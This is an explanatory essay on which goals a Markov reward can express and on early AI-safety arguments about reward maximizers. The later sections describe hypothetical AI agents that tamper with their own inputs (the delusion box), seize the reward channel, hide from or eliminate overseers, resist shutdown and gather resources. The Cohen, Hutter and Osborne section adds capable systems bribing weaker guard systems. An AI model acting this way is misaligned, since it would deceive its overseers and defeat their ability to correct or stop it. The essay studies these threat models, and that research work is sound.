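To find out which goals a Markov reward can express, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. If the same step t comes before two futures, A and B, the difference in utility between t·A and t·B must equal the difference between A and B multiplied by a number γ(t) between 0 and 1. The added step can therefore weaken or eliminate a preference, but it can't reverse it.

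Differences in strength sound like something that only utilities can express, but Bowling and colleagues state the axiom entirely in terms of lotteries. When γ(t) is 1, the agent must be indifferent between these two coin tosses:

- Heads, t followed by A. Tails, B alone.
- Heads, t followed by B. Tails, A alone.

If A is a holiday, B is a week at the office, and t is a day of waiting at an airport, then both tosses give an even chance of the holiday and an even chance of the wait. They differ only in whether the wait goes with the holiday or with the office, and the agent must be indifferent between them. For other values of γ(t), the coin is biased.

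They then prove that a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if some utility function that represents it has the form

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

with the empty history at 0. The utility of a history is the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest. If we apply the formula repeatedly, a history of three steps is worth r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃). With γ the same for every step, this is the ordinary discounted return. A γ of 1 everywhere gives a plain sum, and a γ of 0 at some step means that nothing afterwards counts, as at the end of a game. The current version of the paper cites a formalization of the theorem in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check proofs.

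Some very simple goals do not have this form. Imagine an agent that acts twice, choosing A or B each time, and whose goal is to do two different things. The histories AB and BA score 1, while AA and BB score 0. If the theorem's form applied, we would have

u(AB) = r(A) + γ(A)u(B) = 1

u(AA) = r(A) + γ(A)u(A) = 0

Subtracting the second line from the first gives γ(A) × (u(B) − u(A)) = 1. The same steps for the histories that start with B give γ(B) × (u(A) − u(B)) = 1. Since neither γ can be negative, the first equation requires B on its own to be worth more than A, and the second requires the opposite, so no choice of rewards and discounts satisfies both.

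Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had used a simpler axiom that makes the source of the trouble clear. They call a preference memoryless if the past never affects how the agent ranks possible futures. The agent with two actions breaks this rule because it prefers B after A and A after B. Many ordinary goals also break it, such as taking turns, keeping a promise, or visiting every room once. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh proved that memoryless preferences lead to the same kind of formula, except that the multiplier on the future may exceed 1. A plain sum of rewards requires a stronger axiom, additivity. An even stronger axiom, for agents that care only about where they start and end, makes the utility of a path the score of its last state minus the score of its first.

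A designer who can change what the agent observes can easily fix this failure by including the previous action in each observation. Doing B after A and doing B after B are then different steps, and a Markov reward can give 1 for one and 0 for the other. Whether a reward can express a goal therefore depends partly on what the state contains. A state that meets Sutton and Barto's definition may not contain enough, because information that is irrelevant to predicting the future may still matter to the goal.

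### Goals that resist a single number

Before these theorems, Abel and six colleagues had studied the problem in terms of behaviour in a 2021 paper. As Abel and Ho (2026) recount in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, they divided an agent's possible policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and asked whether some Markov reward gives every acceptable policy a higher value than every unacceptable one. For some divisions in some environments, no such reward exists. One kind of counterexample is the goal of taking a different action in each of two states.

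Another kind of goal cannot be expressed by any reward, even one that depends on the agent's whole history. Suppose an agent starts in state A, and the only acceptable policy keeps it out of state B but would take a particular action in B if it ever got there. A second policy behaves identically in A but would take a different action in B. The two policies produce exactly the same histories, so no reward can separate them. Bowling and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that preferences between policies depend only on the histories they produce. That is reasonable if a goal is about what happens, but a designer may also care what a machine would do in a situation that never arises, which reward cannot express.

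Other goals violate independence, one of the original four axioms. Consider an autonomous taxi that must earn as much as possible while keeping its average energy use at or below 10 units. Plan A earns 3 and uses 10 units, and plan B earns 5 and uses 12, so the taxi should choose A. Now a coin toss decides whether the taxi carries out its plan or stays parked, which earns nothing and uses no energy. On average, plan A then earns 1.5 and uses 5 units, and plan B earns 2.5 and uses 6. Both are within the limit, so the taxi should now choose B. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues make the same point about constrained goals in general with a more abstract example.

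Aversion to risk can cause two problems. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between a further 0 and a further 1. If it always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it chooses whichever number it did not receive, its total is always 1. If the goal is the mean minus three times the variance, these policies score 0.75 and 1, so the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, which requires remembering the first reward. Including that reward in the state would solve this problem. But a general aversion to variance also conflicts with the independence axiom, and memory doesn't help with that. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) argues more broadly that anyone who writes down a Markov reward commits the goal to all five axioms, including completeness,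 and so can't treat happiness and justice as incomparable.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) considers an agent that prefers any safe lottery to any lottery with some chance of a catastrophe. No finite penalty can reproduce this preference, because a small enough risk will always be worth taking for some extra reward. With a penalty of a million, for example, a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe lowers the expected reward by 0.001, which an extra reward of 1 easily outweighs.

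The preference breaks the continuity axiom. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that without continuity, utilities become lists of numbers that the agent compares like words in a dictionary, using the second entry only if the first entries tie. Shakerinava and colleagues extend his result to rewards that arrive over time. For the catastrophe, two numbers are enough, one for safety and one for everything else. In their illustration, a planner gives up a high reward for a safer route, but takes the higher-reward route when both are equally safe. However, exact ties are rare outside such examples. A robot in a real kitchen would hardly ever find two actions with exactly the same chance of causing a death, so the second number would almost never affect what it did.

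Reward is one of several ways to specify an objective. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 of them. Reward machines, for example, add a small set of memory states to the reward, and linear temporal logic lets a designer write conditions such as "always avoid this" and "eventually do that". Each can express tasks that the other cannot. Some of the 17 formalisms can express everything that certain others can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of these more expressive formalisms is practical to optimize. Markov rewards remain popular partly because many algorithms can use them.

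### From histories to worlds

All the theorems so far concern what the agent or its designer observes. Stuart Armstrong's *Utility versus Reward function* compares rewards with utilities over worlds. There, rewards may depend on the agent's whole history, and each world includes that history because the agent is part of the world.

If the agent will act only a fixed number of times, either kind of objective can be converted into the other. To convert reward to utility, we set each world's utility to the total reward in the history it contains, so utility depends only on the agent's own history. One simple way to convert utility to reward is to give zero reward until the last step, and then a reward equal to the expected utility of the world, given the complete history. For the robot with the plant, the reward would be 1 for watering followed by a green image and 0.2 for the photograph followed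 by a green image, so the robot would water the plant.

The camera doesn't supply that reward, so someone has to work out how likely the plant is to be alive, given what the robot did and saw. Armstrong notes that his equivalence holds only for an agent that calculates all such probabilities perfectly.

With no limit on the number of actions, every bounded, discounted reward function still has an equivalent bounded utility function, but some bounded utility functions have no equivalent reward function of this kind. Armstrong's example is a utility function that equals 1 if the agent chooses a certain action forever and 0 otherwise. Two histories that agree for the first million steps must have nearly the same discounted sum of bounded rewards, but this utility function could assign 1 to one history and 0 to the other.

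Armstrong also thought that rewards are most useful when we know the best local moves but not the best outcomes. This is nearly the opposite of Sutton and Barto's advice about chess. They probably disagree because Sutton and Barto were worried about a learner that exploits rewards for subgoals, while Armstrong was worried about a designer who can't say what the final result should look like.

In *Value Under Ignorance*, published in December 2025, Wyeth and Hutter study a version of AIXI that maximizes a utility function u over entire histories instead of its return. They prove that an optimal policy exists if u is continuous, meaning that any two histories have nearly equal utilities if they agree for long enough. Armstrong's "forever" goal is not continuous. Without continuity, an optimal policy may not exist. Wyeth and Hutter give the example of an agent that earns 1 − 1/t for first pressing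 a button at step t, with no discounting. The agent should press the button eventually, but waiting one more step always earns more, so no policy is best.

General utilities also require deciding what it means when percepts stop, which ordinary AIXI settles by default. Some of the programs AIXI considers stop producing percepts after a finite time, and no algorithm can identify them all. The stop can mean that the agent dies, or only that the program predicts nothing from then on. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between a reward of 1 and a reward of 2, but each choice of 2 has a 50% chance of ending the percepts before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has weight 2⁻ᵗ.

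Always choosing 1 is worth 1. If the agent treats the end of its percepts as death, with no further reward, always choosing 2 is worth only 2/3. If it instead treats the missing future as unknown and assumes the worst possible rewards, which are still 1 per step, always choosing 2 is worth 4/3. The agent's choice changes even though its rewards and programs are the same in both cases. Anyone writing a utility function over histories therefore has to decide what unfinished histories are worth.

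Wyeth and Hutter want utilities that a user can specify, because they expect an AIXI that maximizes returns to seek power whatever rewards its creators choose. Their function u scores histories of actions and percepts rather than states of the world. It can give the robot's histories the scores that make it water the plant, but a designer who writes those scores directly has to do the reasoning about plants and cameras for every history the robot might encounter. AIXI's programs may contain something that corresponds to a living plant, but u does not apply to it. In Hibbard's model-based approach, by contrast, the designer's function scores the hidden states and the agent infers them.

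### Expressing a goal and wanting a reward

The theorems of Bowling and colleagues, and of Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, start from a preference and construct a reward that represents it. Abel and Ho compare this with language. They argue that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself and gets its meaning from the preference that the whole reward function expresses.

A goal can be written as a reward if some assignment of numbers has an expected sum that ranks the options correctly. The numbers may exist only on paper. For example, we could describe a robot that wants a living plant by a reward of 1 for each day the plant is alive. No one would have to send the robot that reward, and the robot would have no reason to tamper with our notes. An agent that wants reward, by contrast, is a reward maximizer, and would take another action if it brought the same reward more reliably.

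The word "received" in Sutton's hypothesis makes the two claims easy to confuse. Bowling and colleagues allow the reward to be part of the agent's observation, something the agent can calculate from it, or a signal from an outside observer. They treat separately the case in which a designer has the preferences and a different agent learns. In that case, the theorem gives conditions under which a reward can represent the designer's goal, but it doesn't establish that the agent will adopt the goal or come to want the reward. When Sutton and Barto write that the agent "always learns to maximize its reward", they are describing the agent their framework assumes.

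Olds's hungry rat stopped where it received electric current to its brain and did not go on to eat the mash. Another rat might have run past that point and eaten. We could also write a reward function for that rat, with a reward of 1 for each mouthful, but its goal would still have been the food.

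## Why a reward maximizer has a motive to seize its signal, 2004 to 2022

Early writers on AI alignment mostly described the goals of future AI systems as utility functions, and mentioned reward mainly as an example of what could go wrong. They reasoned that an agent that wants reward will, if it can, take control of whatever supplies the reward. This reasoning was a one-sentence example in 2004 and had become an argument with six stated assumptions by 2022.

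### Goals that are not rewards

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gave two examples of a self-modifying AI that pursues the wrong objective. In one, the objective is a "reward button" that people press when the AI pleases them, and the AI may fill the solar system with ever-larger stored numbers representing its total reward. In the other, the AI's makers train it to make humans smile, and it acquires a utility function satisfied by filling the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

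Both outcomes are terrible for people, but they come from different mistakes. The AI that makes smiley faces pursues something in the world, so a better description of what people value would have changed what it built. The AI with the button maximizes a number, and stricter rules about when to press the button would change how it gets that number only while it depends on people to press it.

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that self-improving systems would be driven to clarify their goals and represent them as "economic utility functions". In a footnote to *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) explained that by an advanced AI's "goal system" they meant a utility function that "encodes value for states of affairs". They contrasted this with a reinforcement-learning agent, "whose only goal is to maximize expected reward". The machine they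 described that aims to maximize the number of paperclips in existence therefore values the paperclips themselves, not a reward for making them.

They gave two reasons for setting reward aside. An agent that wants reward may wirehead. It may also never become superintelligent, because it does not model itself and so cannot protect or improve its own hardware.

Muehlhauser and Helm did not think a utility function over states of affairs would be safe. If an AI's goal were to maximize human pleasure, it might rebuild our brains so that lying motionless on the ground gave us the greatest possible pleasure. If its designers defined pleasure more broadly, as anything that works as a reward signal, it could fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny minds, each with its reward signal at its maximum. This second AI is a utility maximizer, even though its utility function is about reward. Its goal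 is for those signals to be high wherever they are, even if none of them reaches the AI itself.

### Dewey's value learners

Muehlhauser and Helm based their case against reward on two papers from 2011. In one, *Learning What to Value*, Dewey argued that reinforcement learning in the real world can only produce agents whose goal is to maximize expected reward. Since people have other goals, such agents would often work against us. A reward maximizer will try to predict what the person rewarding it will do, and may manipulate that person if this brings more reward.

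Dewey considered two alternatives. The first, an observation-utility maximizer, needs no reward. Its designer supplies a function U that scores histories of actions and observations, and the agent acts to bring about histories with high scores. Any computable agent can be written in this form by letting U be 1 for histories in which every action is the one that agent would have taken anyway, and 0 for all others. A reward maximizer can also be written this way, with the return as U. The form therefore prevents wireheading only if U is well chosen, and the designer has to choose it in advance.

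A value learner is for designers who can't write down U but know what would count as evidence about it. The agent has a probability for each candidate utility function and updates these probabilities as its history grows. It values an action a at

Σ P(h | a) × Σ P(U | h) × U(h)

where the outer sum runs over possible future histories h and the inner sum over candidate functions U.

The plant-keeping robot might think its owner is equally likely to want the plant kept alive or the pot emptied for new seeds. It can do either job without fail, but not both. If it guesses, its expected utility is 0.5. If it asks her first, it loses 0.1 utility but learns which job she wants, so its expected utility is 0.9. Asking scores higher because the formula evaluates each future using what the robot will have learned by then.

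This design protects the agent's evidence only if P(U | h) is sensible. A sensible P(U | h) would treat the owner's answer as evidence of what she wants, but not a recording that the robot plays to itself. If the designer wrote a crude rule that trusted any voice saying "empty the pot", and emptying the pot was easier than keeping the plant alive, the robot would have a reason to play the recording.

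### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, published the same year, Ring and Orseau studied what an ideal agent would do if it could edit its own inputs. Their agents follow AIXI's design but differ in what they try to maximize.

Ring and Orseau divide the world into an inner environment, which contains things like the plant, and a delusion box that sits between the inner environment and the agent. The box stands for any means of changing the agent's inputs, such as a photograph in front of a lens or reprogrammed hardware. Each step goes as follows:

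1. The agent sends out an ordinary action for the inner environment, along with a program d for the box.
2. The inner environment, which cannot read d, responds to the ordinary action with an observation.
3. The box runs d on that observation and passes the result to the agent.

At first d changes nothing. The agent doesn't initially know that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to give the box's existence a probability, P(DB), high enough for their argument to hold. They then compare four agents.

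| Agent | What earns it utility | How it uses the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in the latest observation | Sets every reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show a goal reached | Produces those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next input | Makes its inputs predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments | Does not use it consistently |

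The reinforcement-learning agent receives rewards between 0 and 1. Let r̄ be the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Ring and Orseau compare a pessimistic estimate of using the box with an optimistic estimate of leaving it alone.

- If the agent tries to use the box, it gets 1 per step if the box exists, and in the worst case 0 if it doesn't. That is worth at least P(DB).
- If the agent leaves the box alone, it gets r̄ if the box exists, and in the best case 1 if it doesn't. That is worth at most P(DB) × r̄ + 1 − P(DB), or 1 − P(DB) × (1 − r̄).

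The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

P(DB) > 1 − P(DB) × (1 − r̄)

Moving the last term to the left gives P(DB) × (2 − r̄) > 1, so the condition is

P(DB) > 1 / (2 − r̄)

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 from honest work will use the box once it is more than about 67% sure that the box exists, while an agent that expects 0.9 needs to be about 91% sure. Higher rewards for honest work raise the threshold, but if the box exists and the agent keeps learning about it, the agent's confidence can pass any threshold below 100%.

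The agent may well use the box sooner. If honest work brings r̄ whether or not the box exists, and a failed attempt brings nothing, the agent will try the box once the chance that it exists exceeds r̄, which is 50% in the first case and 90% in the second. If a failed attempt loses the agent no reward, any chance that the box exists is enough.

Hibbard notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments, although written formally, are not complete proofs. Ring and Orseau call them "arguments" for "statements". I doubt a full proof would change the conclusion about the reinforcement-learning agent, because that case is simple.

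### Why the reward channel is not the only problem

The goal-seeking agent receives no reward. Its utility function gives 1 when its observations satisfy a goal, which can happen only once, and each step of delay halves the value. Suppose the shortest series of observations that satisfies the goal has 3 steps, and reaching the goal without the box takes 10. Using the box is worth at least P(DB) × 2⁻³, and reaching the goal without it is worth at most 2⁻¹⁰. The agent will therefore use the box once P(DB) exceeds 2⁻⁷, which is less than 1%.

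Removing the reward signal therefore doesn't solve the problem if the utility function scores only what the agent observes. Hibbard proposed scoring the hidden states of the world instead. A function that depends on the agent's actions as well as its observations can avoid this particular trick.

The prediction-seeking agent uses the delusion box because a constant input is easy to predict. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the environments it still considers possible, weighted by probability. The agent needs fewer mistakes to become convinced that some kind of delusion box exists than to learn exactly how the inner environment works. Once convinced, it can block out the real observations and stop making mistakes.

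The knowledge-seeking agent seeks observations that rule out as many possible environments as possible. The box returns only what the agent's own program specifies, so once the agent knows the box exists, it has little more to learn from using it. Ring and Orseau's argument covers an ideal version of this agent that already knows the true environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best design for artificial general intelligence. It would behave as designed, but the design includes nothing that people want, so the agent would water the plant or let it die depending on which gave it more information.

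Of the three agents that use the box, the reinforcement-learning agent becomes the least helpless. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they no longer perceive the world. The reinforcement-learning agent needs to change only the reward and can leave the rest of each observation alone. Ring and Orseau compare it to a drug user who can still reason and take in information.

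### From reward to self-preservation

So far nothing could harm the agents, because their programs ran outside the environment. Ring and Orseau next put each agent's code inside the environment, where events could change it. For comparison, they defined a survival agent, whose utility is 1 at each step if its code is still the original and 0 otherwise.

They then consider a simple case in which only two programs can run: the reinforcement-learning agent's original code and a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output 0. While the original code runs, the agent uses the box to give itself a reward of 1. If the simpleton replaces it, the reward is 0. The agent therefore gets a reward of 1 exactly when its code is intact, which is also when the survival agent gets utility, so an ideal reward maximizer and an ideal survival agent will do the same things.

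Suppose the agent cares about its next 1,000 rewards and already controls the box. Doing its designers' work can't add anything, because each reward is already at its maximum of 1. But if there is a 1% chance that someone will replace its code right away, eliminating that chance adds 10 to its expected total. So an agent that wants only reward can come to behave as if its only goal were to protect itself.

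Ring and Orseau suggest that an agent could protect itself by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

Their argument covers an ideal agent in a special case, though they think it is reasonable to expect learning agents to end up behaving the same way. It also suggests that Muehlhauser and Helm were too quick to say that a reward maximizer can't protect its hardware. That criticism is fair for AIXI, whose mathematics places it outside the world it acts on, but it doesn't apply to an agent that can learn that its own code is part of the environment.

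### Wireheading and other reward hacking

Later papers explicitly distinguished the intended reward from the one delivered to the agent. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a principal, such as a chess judge, issues an "inner reward" of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. A self-delusion function transforms this into an observed reward, which is the only reward the agent receives. If the agent has altered its sensor to always output 1, it observes a reward of 1 even when it loses.

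*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of agents like AIXI, includes a grid with one tile that lets a visiting agent change its sensors. The agent can then make every reward read as about 10¹⁶, the largest number the software can safely handle. It could never earn that much through ordinary play. The designers put the tile there on purpose, so the demonstration is only an illustration.

According to *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), wireheading is one kind of reward hacking. In other kinds, the measurement works as designed but captures the real objective badly. For example, the vacuum cleaner that dumps out dirt and collects it again really does collect the dirt it gets credit for. A robot that hangs a photograph in front of its camera interferes with the measurement itself. The two problems need different remedies. Counting clean squares instead of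 collected dirt would fix the vacuum cleaner, but a more precise definition of green wouldn't stop the robot from using a photograph.

### Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, argue that careful design is not enough to prevent such failures, because a sufficiently capable agent could take control of whatever process delivers its reward. They call "reward hijacking" the correct way for a reward maximizer to behave. For instance, one explanation AIXI considers is that its reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. If that is true, AIXI will come to believe it, and will find and use any way to seize control of the key.

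Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne developed the argument in a 2022 paper, *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*. Cohen explains it on the podcast Hear This Idea (*Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*). To set aside the problem of measuring what we want, he imagines a magic box with a screen that shows how good the world is, as a number from 0 to 1. A camera points at the screen, a program reads the number in the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward.

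Everything the agent has experienced fits both the distal model, the hypothesis that reward equals the number on the screen, and the proximal model, the hypothesis that reward equals the number the camera sees. An agent that acted on the distal model would try to improve the world, while one that acted on the proximal model would try to control what the camera sees.

The argument depends on six assumptions about sufficiently advanced agents:

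1. The agent comes up with hypotheses about its environment, including where its reward comes from, at least as well as a human would.
2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, which includes weighing the costs and benefits of learning more.
3. It is not so strongly biased towards the distal model that it ignores the proximal one.
4. It can test the two models cheaply.
5. With enough possible actions, some plan for taking control of its reward probably exists, unless there is a theoretical reason to rule this out.
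6. It can probably beat a less capable opponent in any contest that can be won.

One simple test is to hold a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the screen shows 0.6. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.6 and the proximal model predicts 1. The reward is 1, so the agent drops the distal model.

Even an agent that thinks the proximal model unlikely may find the test worthwhile. Suppose it gives that model a 1% probability, success would raise its reward from 0.6 to 1 at every later step, and running the test means forgoing one step's reward. If a million steps remain, the expected gain is 0.01 × 0.4 × 1,000,000 = 4,000, compared with the 0.6 it forgoes. The test isn't worthwhile if only five steps remain, because the expected gain is then 0.02.

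After the test, the agent has a motive to control what the camera sees for as long as possible. People would shut it down if they caught it holding up pieces of paper, so it also has to prevent that. Cohen argues that it would never have enough security, because it would still act to raise its chance of maximum reward from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. It might even build defences against comets. All this takes energy, and the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* summarizes the conclusion that the agent would outcompete us for it, leaving none for things like growing food.

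One of the interviewers asked why the agent wouldn't simply change its own code, which sounds easier than taking over the world. Cohen replied that setting a memory cell to the maximum would bring little reward if someone switched off the computer the next day, so the agent would still have to protect the computer.

The other interviewer suggested that designers could hold up the paper themselves a few times during training, to show the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the designers would need some way to tell the agent this, such as a button they press when a reward is wrong. The agent could then adopt a slightly longer proximal model, in which reward is what the camera sees whenever no one is pressing the button. Cohen acknowledged that enough tricks like this might make the proximal model too complicated for the agent to consider, and said he would like to see people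 investigate the idea.

### Where the assumptions can fail

Cohen doesn't think all six assumptions must hold. The third probably fails for a program that has only played chess, because "reward comes from winning" is a much simpler explanation than one involving a planet, a computer and a circuit that records who won. An agent that works in the real world has to understand computers and cameras anyway, so the proximal model adds little complexity.

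A myopic agent, which cares only about its next few rewards, can make the fourth assumption false, since it would then lose more reward by running the test than it would gain. Cohen and colleagues used this idea in their 2021 design, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). The computer sits in a sealed room with a human operator, and the agent maximizes reward only for the current episode, which ends when the operator leaves. By the time the agent's actions could affect the outside world, it has received every reward it cares about, so it gains nothing from taking power there.

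BoMAI would need far too much computation to build, and its safety result depends on a formal assumption about how the agent models the world. But BoMAI does show that an agent can maximize reward without a motive to seize power. That motive requires long-term plans and a way for the agent's actions to affect its future rewards.

Using several AI systems to guard against the most capable one doesn't obviously help. If the guards want reward too, Cohen argues, the most capable system could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and they would have no reason to refuse. This argument also assumes that the guards would trust the offer.

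### Whether the agent plans for reward

The main objection to Cohen, Hutter and Osborne is that their argument assumes an agent that plans for reward. By 2022, other researchers were arguing that training with reward need not produce such an agent. An interviewer illustrated this with dog breeding. If you repeatedly breed from the dog in each litter that does best at a task, later dogs may be very good at the task without ever learning that anyone was selecting them.

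Cohen gave two main reasons for the assumption. First, an agent that isn't trying to get reward is unlikely to get far more of it than any human could. Second, in some tasks the agent has to learn what counts as success as it goes along. He imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it has to use the early attempts to discover what raises the score and the later ones to raise it. Whatever we call the score, the agent treats an observation as evidence about its goal, and it can tamper with that observation.

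He also thinks the dispute is partly about words. If someone says that a chess program just wants to win, he would say that the program believes reward comes from winning. He prefers his version because it draws attention to how strongly biased the program must be never to consider other sources of reward.

The video game example gives good reason to expect some agents to pursue a score deliberately. But treating a score as evidence about a goal is different from having the score as the goal. Dewey's value learners also use observations as evidence about what to maximize, and one with good rules for evidence gives no weight to a score it has faked.

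The test with the piece of paper has the same limitation, because it changes the behaviour only of a robot that already wanted reward. Suppose the plant-keeping robot tries the photograph once and gets a reward of 1 while the plant wilts. It now knows that its reward depends on the image. If it wants reward, it will leave the photograph up, but if it wants a living plant, it will take the photograph down and go back to watering.

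AIXI plans for reward by definition, but a trained system might not. Cohen's argument seems strongest for an agent that must keep learning new tasks from a score, since it can't do those tasks with a goal fixed beforehand.

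## Judging the future by the utility function held now, 2003 to 2021

If a photograph of a healthy plant blocks a robot's camera while the real plant wilts, the robot will take the photograph down if its goal is a living plant, but leave it up if its goal is reward. To build the first kind of agent, several researchers proposed that the agent predict what each plan would do to the world and score that prediction with its current utility function. Such an agent gains nothing from a plan that only improves what its camera shows or gives it goals that are easier to meet.

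### Keeping the present goal

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that can rewrite any part of its own code. One part deals with the environment, and another searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the program's hardware, code, surroundings and utility function. The program rewrites itself only after proving that doing so now brings more utility than leaving the code alone. The value of leaving the code alone includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so the program doesn't automatically take the first small gain. It may replace its utility function, but only if it can prove that the new one is better by the standard of the old one.

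Suppose a Gödel machine ran the plant-keeping robot, with a utility of 1 for each day the plant is alive. It could consider a rewrite that sets its utility to 1 every day, whatever happens. After the rewrite, every future would get the highest possible utility. But the machine has to judge the rewrite beforehand, by the number of days the plant would be alive. The rewrite scores lower by that measure, because a robot whose utility no longer depended on the plant would keep it alive for fewer days.

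Judging the future by the utility function held now protects whatever objective a machine starts with. Schmidhuber's typical utility function is the expected sum of future rewards, which makes the machine a reward maximizer. He mentions environments in which the best policy is to activate a pleasure centre repeatedly, as fast as possible. There the machine might delete most of its own software, including the part that searches for proofs, because running that software would slow it down.

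Omohundro made the argument for AI systems in general, without requiring proofs, in the paper on AI drives that he put online in November 2007. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a short talk about the paper, he imagines an agent that loves books. A fault or an arsonist's suggestion might give it the goal of burning them. It would then work against everything it had wanted, so a book-loving agent that foresees this will guard against it. An agent best serves its current utility function if its later self keeps maximizing that function.

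He allowed three exceptions:

- The utility function may be about itself. An agent whose utility is the length of time for which its stored utility function has the value zero should overwrite that function.
- The utility function may take up so much memory that deleting parts the agent never expects to use is worthwhile.
- The agent may gain from a visible change of goals. If it starts to value revenge, even at a cost to itself, and shows others that it has done so, they may be less likely to harm it.

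Omohundro also applied the rule to wireheading. A chess-playing robot will have a register, a small piece of memory, that counts its wins. If its utility is the number in the register, it can increase that number directly without playing chess. But if its utility depends on the games it actually wins, changing the number doesn't increase its utility. Omohundro therefore expected almost all self-improving systems to protect both their utility functions and whatever they use to measure utility.

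Judging the future by its current utility function removes a reason for the chess robot to fake success, but the robot still isn't safe, because it has reasons to seek power. It can't win games once it is switched off, so Omohundro expected it to resist being switched off, and to take resources from others if that helped it play.

### Hibbard's two steps

Omohundro didn't explain how an agent that receives only percepts could have a utility function about the world. Hibbard offered a two-step method.

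In the first step, the agent infers a model from its history h of actions and observations. The model is a program q that simulates the environment, with random choices where needed, and the agent picks the q that maximizes

P(h | q) × 2^(−length of q in bits)

The first factor measures how well the program fits the history, and the second favours short programs. In one of Hibbard's illustrations, a program produces the observation 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2 at each step. It gives the sequence 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A program that tosses a fair coin would give it 0.125. The first program fits slightly better, but each extra bit of length halves a program's score, so the fair-coin program scores higher if it is at least one bit shorter. Fit would count for more with a longer history.

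The second step is the averaging over hidden events introduced at the start, now with the inferred program q as the model:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × U(h, z)

Here z is a possible history of the program's internal states, and U is the designer's function.

For the plant-keeping robot, the first step is the easier one to get wrong. Its early model might not distinguish a green image from a living plant. If the robot then hung the photograph and saw the image turn green, it would conclude that photographs revive plants. With that model, even a utility function about living plants would favour the photograph. But when the photograph comes down, the camera shows a plant that has been drying out the whole time. To explain this, the robot needs a model that includes something that kept changing while out of sight.

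Once the robot has such a model and the designer's description of a living plant applies to the hidden variable instead of the image, the second step correctly assigns low utility to a green image produced by a photograph. The robot therefore waters the plant.

Hibbard first gives the agent a temporary utility function that rewards exploration, so that it can learn its model. The agent switches to its permanent utility function after a set number of steps, or once its predictions are accurate enough.

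### An agent that could fake its own view

Hibbard tested the idea on two small artificial environments. One is essentially a hidden switch that is either on or off. The switch keeps its position for four steps and is then set again at random. At each step the agent guesses the next position and scores 1 if it is right. Normally the agent receives a signal showing the switch's position, but it can replace that signal with any value it chooses, which gives it a simple version of Ring and Orseau's delusion box.

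During its training period, the agent experiments by faking the signal for a step or two. When it stops, it finds that the signal returns to its earlier value. Something other than the signal must have stored that value, so the agent's model comes to include a switch.

An agent that watches the switch can predict three positions out of four with certainty and has an even chance of guessing the fourth, so it averages (3 × 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875. An agent that always fakes the signal can't see the switch, so its guesses are right only half the time. If the designer had scored each guess against the signal instead, the agent could make the signal match every guess and score 1 each time.

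| What the guess has to match | Average score if the agent watches | Average score if it fakes the signal |
|---|---|---|
| The switch | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| The signal | 0.875 | 1 |

In Hibbard's other example, the agent has to match a variable it never observes. It infers the value from two variables it can see, which usually follow a repeating cycle of seven steps. Each step has a 1% chance of disruption, so an agent that stopped observing the two variables would gradually lose track of the cycle. Again, the agent does better by not distorting its observations.

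Hibbard acknowledges that these two examples do not prove that any broad class of agents never deceives itself. Both examples also help his case, because an agent that fakes the signal loses information it needs. He notes that in a completely predictable environment, an agent with an accurate model would have no further use for observations, so faking them would neither help nor harm it.

The design also requires an accurate model. Hibbard (2013) accepts this in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, but argues that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

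### Evidence and what it is evidence of

The objection to de Blanc's essay is that an agent has only its sense data, so its utility can depend on nothing else. If that were right, all such designs would fail.

The premise is true, but the conclusion confuses the agent's evidence with what the agent evaluates. A doctor may know about a tumour only from scans, but a doctor who wants the patient to recover won't be satisfied by swapping the scan for a healthy person's. The scan matters because it shows the patient's condition, and the replacement doesn't show that.

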